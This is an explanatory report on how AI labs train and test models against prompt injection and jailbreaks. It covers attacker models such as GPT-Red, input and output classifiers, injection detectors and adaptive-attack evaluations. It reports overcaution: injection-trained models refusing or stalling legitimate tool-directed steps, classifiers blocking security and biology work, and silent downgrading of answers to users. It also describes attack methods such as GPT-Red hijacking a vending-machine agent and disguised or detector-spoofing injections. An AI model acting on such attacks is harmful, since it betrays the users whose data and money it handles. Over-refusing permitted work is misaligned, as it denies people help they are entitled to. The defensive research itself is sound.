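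In its 2025 account of hardening Gemini, Google DeepMind describes continually running a set of automated attacks against successive versions of the model. The attacks changed their wording in response to what Gemini did, and the team fine-tuned the model on the results. Gemini became harder to hijack but not immune. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) places this work among earlier efforts that either prompted an existing model to attack or trained an attacker on narrow goals in a few settings.

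### Why a fixed stock of attacks runs out

A model can learn to recognise the attacks in its training data without learning to resist attacks in general. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happened with SecAlign and similar methods, whose developers built their training attacks from a handful of templates. A model trained on these attacks reacts to text that looks like an injection but doesn't check whether its own next step serves the user's request, so an attacker can evade the defence by pursuing the same goal with different wording.

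He and colleagues tested seven defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, using tasks from AgentDojo. For the most successful attack on each defence, the success rate averaged 21.7% when the attacks were written in advance and 41.8% when a program revised them after seeing how the defended agent behaved. The released successor to SecAlign was among the defences that looked strong in the first test and weak in the second, where success rates reached 50%. Some of this gap may come from the choice of cases, because He and colleagues ran the first test on 420 cases and the second on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable.

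He and colleagues' own method, RETA, adapts deliberative alignment by having the model reason about the user's request instead of a safety policy. Before each step, the model reasons about whether that step follows from the request. He and colleagues generate the training attacks with another model, which earns extra reward for rewording injections in ways its earlier attacks didn't. After training, six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded 2.92% of the time on one small model and 3.75% on another. With 40 cases per attack, that is seven and nine successes out of 240, so the true rates could well be 5% or more. He and colleagues also chose the six attacks themselves. Still, the result suggests that training can help against attackers who adapt, provided the training attacks are varied enough.

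### Training an attacker and a defender together

OpenAI has pursued the same idea on a far larger scale. It trained a model, GPT-Red, to find successful attacks on other models, mainly prompt injections. OpenAI used self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders learn at the same time, each side improving against the other.

Each round of training begins with an ordinary task, such as summarising email. OpenAI takes most of these tasks from the collections it already uses to train its models to do useful work, so the attacks can cover new kinds of work as the models learn them. The training program picks a defender, a place where hostile text may appear, such as the body of one email, and a goal for the attacker, such as sending private data to an outside address. GPT-Red, the attacker, typically sees the user's latest request and the original email. It drafts an attack, tries it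 on the defender, and revises it based on the result. Once GPT-Red submits a final version, the program discards the trial runs, inserts the attack into the email, and has the defender continue the task from that point.

Wallace and colleagues restrict GPT-Red to what a real outsider might control. It may alter one tool response, or a few files that carry no special authority. It can't rewrite the file containing the user's standing instructions to the agent, or change how a search tool works. Some rounds also cap the length of the attack or require it to match the tool's usual format. Ordinary software and grading models check whether attacks follow the rules, and an attack that breaks them earns no reward. Without these limits, GPT-Red could win by doing things no outsider can do, and the defender would learn little of use. Unlike most real attackers, GPT-Red can sometimes read the defender's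 full record of work, often including the probabilities the defender assigned to its words.

In the email task, GPT-Red earns a reward if the private data is sent out and its attack followed the rules. The defender earns a reward only if it ignores the planted instruction and finishes the summary. The training therefore doesn't favour an assistant that stops work at the first odd message, because it would defeat the attack but leave the summary unfinished.

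The rewards for jailbreaks work differently because the user's request is itself the attack. A grading model scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker is rewarded for raising that score and the defender for lowering it. The program rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for something like a translation, because the user would gain nothing new from the answer. A defender could keep this score low by refusing everything, so OpenAI needs separate tests on harmless requests to detect that.

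Smaller controlled experiments show which parts of the design mattered. With the same number of queries, an attacker that revised one attack based on each result succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts. Wallace and colleagues also trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its drafts, and a model that kept learning. Training against the model that kept learning produced the most robust defenders, and did so fastest.

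Early versions of GPT-Red also lacked variety, often settling on one narrow type of attack when they faced a single defender. He and colleagues dealt with this problem by rewarding novelty, while OpenAI made the attacker face many defenders with different weaknesses. In one run against nine defenders, attacks that beat one often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks to each defender.

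Self-play also works less well when the scoring is flawed. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous rules, causing the grading program to record a failure when the defender had done nothing clearly wrong. The defender learns nothing useful from these failures. OpenAI later revised the tests to remove some of the ambiguity.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training used about as much compute as OpenAI spent on reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run ever documented. They had already used weaker predecessors in training each production model since GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), dates this from GPT-5.3. Frontier labs are among the few organisations that could afford such a run, since they already spend as much on making each new model more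 capable.

Training made GPT-Red a strong attacker. OpenAI recreated the scenarios of a public prompt injection contest with GPT-5.1 as the defender, and GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human contestants. Part of that lead came from being able to test draft attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did much better once it could query the defender. Wallace and colleagues add that humans may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never consider.

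GPT-Red also succeeded outside the laboratory, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine Andon Labs had installed in OpenAI's office. The agent talked to customers, set prices and ordered stock. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. Such a model would be useful to criminals. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use and separate from the models it sells, and any lab that copies the method would need to guard its attacker as carefully.

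### How robust the trained models are

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a family of three models released in July 2026, of which Sol is the largest. To test whether this training carried over to harder attacks, Wallace and colleagues ranked the attacks by how often they had worked, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole collections of tasks from training, including all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each held-back set, and 89% in the best case. That is real progress, given how hard the attacks were, but at least 11% of the attacks in each set still succeeded.

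The figures that OpenAI publicised are much lower because they average over everything GPT-Red tried. In *direct* injection, where a user tries to override the system's or developer's instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attempts. For indirect injection, the kind that threatens the email assistant, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a failure rate of 3.77%. OpenAI has since published scores for GPT-6. For Astra, the strongest model in that family at its launch, they appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September. The scores for October's versions of the cheaper Sol and Luna come from a Chinese news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. As failure rates, they are:

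| Model | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% |

The indirect failure rate fell about eighteenfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-5.6 Sol and about a 19% chance against Astra. But not all users got this improvement. In October, OpenAI gave Sol to ChatGPT's paying customers and Luna to its free users, and Luna's indirect failure rate was 20 times Astra's September figure, assuming OpenAI ran the same test both times. A lab that advertises the robustness of its best model should therefore also report the robustness of the model behind each product.

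Two features of these tests make the attack success rates lower than a determined attacker would achieve. OpenAI divides successes by the total number of queries to the defender, and GPT-Red uses many of those queries to try out early drafts. A long search that ends in a working attack can therefore add very little to the rate. The defender was also trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker used to test it. However, OpenAI tests the model without the other safeguards used in its products, which raises the rates.

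Tests with other attackers give some idea of how far the resistance extends. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 contest, none truly succeeded against GPT-5.6, but those attacks were already old and the attackers had no chance to revise them. The testing company Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks, selected from its 2026 contests, on both generations. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. Astra's failure rate against GPT-Red would imply a success rate of only about 3% over 15 independent attempts. The two results don't conflict, because the scenarios differ, but the rate against GPT-Red doesn't predict the rate against every attacker.

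OpenAI's older fixed tests show when the improvement began. On one that puts attacks in the output of connected services, such as email, GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of attacks, GPT-5.2 97.1%, and GPT-5.5 practically all, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). On a harder test involving search and function calls, scores rose more gradually, from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The timing fits the introduction of GPT-Red's predecessors, but each new model also differed in other ways, so these figures can't show how much of the gain came from self-play. OpenAI retired both tests by September because recent models did so well on them.

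Resistance to jailbreaks did not improve as much as resistance to injection. GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5 when attackers adapted over several turns of conversation. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had received less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and images. Astra later did better against multi-turn jailbreak attackers that OpenAI had kept out of its training, so the weakness may have come more from where OpenAI focused its effort than from a limit of the method.

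Astra's 0.21% failure rate against indirect attacks may be tolerable for an assistant that files receipts, but it is hard to accept for one that can empty a bank account and receives messages from thousands of strangers.

### What resistance costs in usefulness

Some training can raise a model's score against attacks by making it do less. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to change a password without further help. The service sends a verification code, which the assistant can read with its tools. The original model fetches the code and completes the change. After training against injection, the model stops and asks the user for the code. It has learned to treat text from tools as information but not as guidance, even when the task depends on following it.

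Dhouib and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in training, which repeatedly penalises the model for following planted instructions but rarely rewards it for following legitimate ones from the same source. In their method, a frozen copy of the model generates and solves small tasks, many of which require following such legitimate instructions. It also writes injections to hide in the tool outputs. They then train a second copy, the student, to continue each task as the frozen copy did without the injection.

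The training minimises

$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i \,\|\, p(\cdot\mid h'_i)\big),$$

where $q_i$ is the frozen copy's set of probabilities for the next token at point $i$, computed from the clean text, and $p$ is the student's. The text the student sees, $h'_i$, is sometimes clean and sometimes contains an injection. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. On clean text, the formula holds the student to its original behaviour. On attacked text, it teaches the student to behave as if the attack weren't there. This is the same goal as in OpenAI's 2024 training, but the target now covers every token the model might produce, and comes from the model itself.

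Dhouib and colleagues compared RAISED with SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, on two open models, Gemma-4-12B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. They used AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tool outputs can contain legitimate instructions alongside hostile ones. The figures are percentages:

| Model and training | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn tasks completed, no attack | AgentDyn attack success |
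|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 84.5 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| Gemma, SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma, RAISED | 83.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron, original | 48.5 | 11.7 | 25.0 | 17.6 |
| Nemotron, SecAlign++ | 50.2 | 4.0 | 22.2 | 7.8 |
| Nemotron, RAISED | 50.2 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 1.9 |

On Gemma, both methods nearly eliminated successful attacks. With SecAlign++, Gemma completed about a quarter fewer AgentDyn tasks than before, while with RAISED it completed nearly as many. The loss depends on the model and the kind of task. Nemotron lost much less, and on five other tests of tool use, without attacks, Gemma with SecAlign++ did about as well as the original or better. Dhouib and colleagues stopped the SecAlign++ training early to preserve usefulness. They say longer training lowers attack success further but damages more of the model's abilities.

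Dhouib and colleagues state that all these attacks are static, written without reference to the defended model. Given what He and colleagues found when their attackers adapted, the 1% is not a reliable guide to the rate against a determined attacker. The evidence on usefulness doesn't depend on whether the attacks adapt, and it shows that this kind of training need not make a model much less useful, at least for models of this size. Dhouib and colleagues also present RAISED as an addition to access controls and sandboxes, not a replacement for them.

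OpenAI's own results show a smaller drawback. Its IH-Challenge training set gives the model simple rules from a higher-ranked source, such as never revealing a PIN, and lets an attacker write a lower-ranked message that tries to make the model break them. A program can check whether it did. After this training, GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between developer and user instructions rose from 0.83 to 0.95. OpenAI reports the side effects under the heading "No capability regressions". Scores on hard science and mathematics questions held steady, but the rate at which the model's chat answers beat those of an older model, o1, fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a separate preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The answers had become somewhat less appealing, which matters to a company selling a chatbot.

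OpenAI says that training GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red didn't affect its normal capabilities or make it refuse legitimate requests. This is plausible because a defender had to finish its task to earn rewards. But OpenAI suspects that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher jailbreak scores reflect a broader tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate. According to 鲍, OpenAI also found that its newer models sometimes mistake obstacles in a test for prompt injections. An agent that made this mistake in real work might dismiss a genuine warning as an attack. The task completion rates that labs publish should therefore cover tasks in which the agent should follow what a tool returned.

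### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All of this training changes when a model uses its knowledge but does not remove that knowledge. A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a successful jailbreak reveals less.

Keeping harmful knowledge out of a model matters most when a developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's classifiers, account checks or logs. Trained refusals come with the weights, but that person can weaken or remove them with further training. Missing knowledge is harder to restore, because they have to find the material and either train the model on it or supply it in the prompt, which takes some of the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

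How well removal works depends on the subject. Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming knowledge, which a lab can't remove from a model it wants to sell to programmers. Removing hacking knowledge also takes it away from people who test their own systems for weaknesses. Removal may work better for narrow specialist knowledge that a capable model couldn't easily work out from its other knowledge.

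Removing dangerous knowledge from a model does nothing against prompt injection, because the model needs no such knowledge to forward someone's sales figures. A company that builds an email assistant on downloaded weights is protected only by the resistance the model's developer trained into it and any filters and permissions the company adds.

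## Experiments on classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented filters against jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced them in *Constitutional Classifiers*, and Anthropic has since published a successor that uses less compute.

### From a written list to a working filter

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the allowed part includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. The forbidden part includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found the allowed part essential for keeping the classifier from blocking too much.

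They then generated the training examples. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote requests covering both parts of the list, and answers to them. The researchers made more examples from these by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent further attacks, and added harmless requests collected from contractors. If the lab later changes the list, it can rerun the whole process.

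Sharma and colleagues trained two language models on this material. The input classifier screens the request, and the output classifier screens the answer as the main model generates it. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Because this check runs during generation, users can still watch an answer appear word by word.

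Let $y$ be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let $p_t$ be the classifier's estimate after $t$ tokens. Training minimises

$$-\sum_t \big[\,y\log p_t+(1-y)\log(1-p_t)\,\big],$$

plus a term that preserves the classifier's general grasp of language. As training proceeds, the researchers gradually replace $p_t$ with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the classifier works in use, where a single estimate above the threshold ends the answer and a lower one later can't bring it back.

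Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying many pairs, one threshold for each classifier, and keeping the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed the share of ordinary multi-turn conversations that were blocked to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points. The number of jailbreaks such a system misses therefore depends partly on how many harmless conversations the company is willing to block.

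### What happened when people attacked it

Anthropic first tested a prototype classifier covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to attack the prototype, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. This meant using one technique to get answers to all ten forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Nobody managed this in an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts. One report seemed to show a success, but it resulted from a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Labs therefore need to test the software around a classifier as well as the classifier itself.

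The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that covered only chemical weapons and had smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. They tested it on jailbreaks that a program had generated in advance. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that 86% of these succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. The classifiers increased the compute needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

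Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. But that figure is for one narrow subject. When Sharma and colleagues used the same improved method with the prototype's broader list, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. Even the narrow version had a more noticeable effect on harmless chemistry questions.

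In February 2025, Anthropic put a model guarded by classifiers online for a week and invited the public to attack it. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

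The conditions favoured the attackers in two ways. They could learn at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real poisoner would have to try the recipe. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a product it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. But real attackers have longer than a week. The challenge suggests that the classifiers made a universal jailbreak hard to find but didn't prevent one.

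### A cheaper successor

The original design judged requests and answers separately. Attackers exploited this by scattering a request among harmless material, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to anyone who hadn't seen the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's response. A model forced to disguise its answers makes more mistakes. On a set of hard science questions, two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% and 49%. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

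Their first remedy was an "exchange" classifier, which reads each answer together with the request. It was harder to get past than the older pair but took 50% more compute to run. They then put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it, to check everything and pass on only what looks suspicious. False positives at this stage use some extra compute but don't cause refusals, so the classifier can be very sensitive. OpenAI also uses two stages, but according to Cunningham and colleagues its first stage looks for sensitive topics, such as biology, rather than jailbreaks.

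In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed while writing:

$$p_t=\sigma(w\cdot\psi_t+b).$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the model's internal activity at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Smoothing the score over neighbouring tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering the probe. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines the two scores. This works better than either alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

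The table compares the versions. A high-risk flaw is an attack that gets adequate answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk flaws per 1,000 attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

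The clearest gain is the lower cost. Anthropic says the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model, which makes screening everything much easier to justify. Accuracy improved less than Anthropic's publicity implies. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. In the like-for-like comparison, the older design's refusal rate was 0.073%, so the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

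The evidence on robustness is also more limited than the table suggests. The final system's rate is based on a single flaw, found in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours of work. At the older design's rate, the same number of attempts would have found three or four flaws on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. No one in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version either. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A lab that reports finding no universal jailbreak should therefore say who looked, for how long and with what tools.

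### Blocking some harmless requests on purpose

A lab can set a classifier's threshold so low that it blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin larger than ever before for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 with strict limits on cybersecurity and biology.

Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (clearly harmless) to 100 (clearly harmful), that real harm begins at 70, and that the lab blocks everything from 40 up. A jailbreak that makes every request look 20 points safer lets through requests that really score between 40 and 60. The attacker has beaten the classifier and gained nothing dangerous. In general, if the threshold is $\tau$ and harm begins at $h$, a disguise worth $d$ points exposes harmful answers only when

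$$d>h-\tau.$$

This protects against small bypasses as long as requests that look more suspicious are more harmful, but not against a disguise that makes a very dangerous request look entirely innocent. A universal jailbreak also gets past the whole margin. The lab decides where harm begins, so calling a bypass "minor" is partly a judgement about its own product. The dispute over Fable 5 in June depended on such a judgement.

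### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Even an accurate classifier will mostly block honest people if attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its blocks are correct. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $t$ the share of those that the classifier catches and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of correct blocks is

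$$\frac{t\pi}{t\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

Catching the one remaining harmful request would barely change the result. If the false-positive rate fell to 0.05%, there would still be about 500 wrongful blocks, and about 17% of all blocks would be correct. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, which is roughly the share of requests that are harmful.

A lab therefore can't treat one block as evidence that a user is malicious. If it banned everyone whose request the classifier blocked, about 98% of the bans in this example would be mistakes. Repeated blocks, or review by a person or a stronger model, are better grounds for a ban.

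The 5,000 wrongful blocks also won't be spread evenly. If security work makes up 1% of traffic, or 10,000 requests, and all the wrongful blocks fall on it, the classifier blocks half of those requests even though its overall false-positive rate is 0.5%. Long automated tasks are more likely to be interrupted because they involve many requests. If an agent makes 200 requests while checking a program, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being wrongly blocked, the agent has a 63% chance of at least one interruption. Labs should therefore publish false-positive rates for the professions most affected, and per session as well as per request.

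Classifiers also block legitimate work by defenders, and better training can't entirely prevent this. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware; high-risk "dual use"; low-risk "dual use"; and benign uses, such as fixing a known flaw. The high-risk dual-use group includes penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own systems. Anthropic acknowledges that this differs from a crime in who does the work and with what authorisation. The text of a request rarely proves either, so at Fable 5's launch the classifiers blocked the whole group. They also blocked much of the low-risk group as part of the safety margin. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, a French trade-press report from June 2026, describes researchers' frustration that even simple code analysis set off the filters.

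False positives matter less when a flag doesn't trigger any automatic action. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Anthropic that works this way. After each answer, Claude gets a short instruction to rate the conversation's safety and its priority for human review. On Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. With the same 100 harmful cases in a million, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms for 78 correct ones. That would be far too many for automatic refusals, but the ratings are still useful for deciding which conversations to examine first. Zhang and colleagues say the system has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. However, the rating comes too late to stop the answer, and a prompt that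 has misled the model might also distort its rating.

### Sending blocked requests to a weaker model

A lab can make wrongful blocks less harmful by having a weaker model answer the blocked requests. When Fable 5's biology classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which knows less about dangerous biology. Blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. A student whose question about cells is wrongly blocked still gets a good answer, while an attacker gets only what the weaker model can and will provide. Because wrongful blocks do less harm, the lab can use a wider safety margin.

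Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and diverted them to Opus 5. In August it rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session, partly because Anthropic had begun to allow searches for software flaws, though not writing code to exploit them. In November, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. A lab can therefore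 undo much of an overcautious launch within months. But a fall in blocking shows better accuracy only if the classifier still catches as many attacks, so labs should publish both the change in blocking and the share of attacks caught.

The user also has to know about the switch. At first, Fable 5 gave worse answers to people who asked for help with training frontier models, without notifying them. After a backlash, Anthropic began openly sending those requests to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A silent switch would be especially bad for a security team, which might conclude that its software was safe because a weaker model found no flaws.

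### Wider access for vetted users

Switching professional defenders to a weaker model, even openly, denies the stronger model to the people who need it most. Labs can address this by checking who the user is. By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some customers from its weapons classifiers after manually reviewing their legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security. It now runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Security teams can apply through the cybersecurity programme for advanced capabilities on models including Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos is the same model as Fable but has looser safeguards.

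Vetting shows the lab who is making a request and what they are authorised to do, which the text alone can't establish. If only one in a million requests from vetted teams is harmful, the classifier in the example would block about 5,000 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stopped. Relaxing the classifier for these teams is then reasonable, provided the lab keeps watching for stolen accounts and misuse by insiders.

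The drawback is that defenders depend on the lab to decide whom to trust and how fast. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, and security teams elsewhere had to wait. A narrower product can reach more people. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Anthropic had made Mythos 5 available inside Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs but doesn't let the customer ask the model for anything else.

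### Detecting planted instructions

In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a prompt injection detector for web-browsing agents. The detector reads the user's request, the page's underlying code and a screenshot, because attackers can hide instructions in the code or the image. It runs alongside the agent and finishes before the agent does, so it adds no delay.

Cao and colleagues trained the detector on about 177,000 examples from real websites and from imitation email, messaging, shopping and social media services. Roughly half contained an injection. Many of the others had harmless text inserted in the same kinds of places, such as a pop-up or a message, so that the detector wouldn't learn to treat every notice as an attack. The researchers then added attacks on the detector itself, such as planted text imitating its "benign" verdict. After this stage, both versions of the detector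 caught every injection accompanied by such text, while one version trained without it caught as few as 17%. In the last stage, an attacking model kept revising its injections, and the detector trained on those that got through.

WARD caught every injection in four outside test sets. Detectors built to find harmful content did very badly, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision caught no injections in any set. This supports Willison's warning against using such detectors for prompt injection. General-purpose models did much better when asked to look for injections. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught at least 95% in every set, though it raised more false alarms than WARD on Cao and colleagues' own test.

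A detector that raises too many false alarms is unusable. In 802 ordinary web tasks, WARD wrongly flagged about 0.25% of steps, compared with 7% and 13% for two versions of an earlier detector by some of the same researchers. But attacks are far more common in the test sets than on the web. If one page in 10,000 carries an injection, a 0.25% rate means about 25 false alarms for each real injection. An agent that visits 100 pages would have about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent.

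WARD also misses some attacks. When a program revised its attacks up to ten times, it got past the detector in about 3% to 6% of cases. Adaptive attacks from another research group's test, which covers tasks such as summarising documents, beat WARD about 3% of the time and two older detectors 92% of the time. Even a 3% failure rate is too high to rely on WARD alone to protect the owner's sales figures from a stranger's email.

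### Filters that look for known secrets

Ordinary software can do better when it is given the exact information to block. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including a login token, in a chatbot's confidential instructions and had an automated attacker pose as a user and try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages a round for up to 500 rounds, building on the messages that had worked best. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

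Rules in the prompt, markers around the user's text and screening of incoming messages each failed within 300 rounds when used alone. Some lasted more than 200 rounds, so they would have looked safe in a short test. Only the two set-ups with an output filter withstood the attacks. The filter was a few lines of application code that blocked any answer containing a piece of the confidential instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but they describe three runs of 5,000 attacks on each of the two set-ups, which add up to 30,000.

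This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers detected leaks much as the filter did, by searching for exact matches. If the chatbot had encoded a token or described it indirectly, both the filter and the scoring would have missed it. The authors acknowledge this gap, and that they didn't test multi-turn conversations. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. The claim that every other defence broke also needs qualifying. In their tests with the filter removed and all the other defences combined, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest leak score was too low for any of these to include a secret.

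The underlying principle is still sound for passwords and access keys, because the list is short, the application knows every one, and no prompt can make a text search skip a match. Deep and colleagues also advise keeping such secrets out of the prompt and letting separate software use them, which is better still because a model can't reveal a secret it never receives.

None of this applies to instructions for making a poison. A lab can't list every sentence that would help a poisoner, because the same instructions can appear in any wording or language. Blocking them requires judging what the text means, so the lab has to rely on a trained classifier, which will miss some harmful text and block some harmless text.

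## Tests by attackers who adapt

Developers usually choose the attacks they test their defences on, and they often choose existing ones, which makes the defences look stronger than they are. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so their own staff warned these labs of the problem in October 2025.

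### Defences that held only against old attacks

Three of the 12 defences change only the prompt, and two of them target injection. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay it special attention, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but a program that revised its attacks according to the results succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The third, RPO, adds a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks, and an attacking model that learned from its results got past it 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, who found 265 working attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Much the same kinds of attack worked with these defences as without them, which suggests that the defences had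 blocked little beyond a particular list of attacks.

The researchers designed the tests to favour the attacker. For each defence, they picked the type of attack they thought most likely to work, and they put no tight limit on computing. They also considered several levels of access, from an attacker who sees only the model's answers to one who can read its weights. They argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of ordinary AI chips can break it in a day. That is a fair standard for a defence claimed to be robust, but it doesn't show how many resources an attack needs, and a thief who wants one company's sales figures may not have a cluster. The researchers also tested each defence alone, whereas a lab can combine several.

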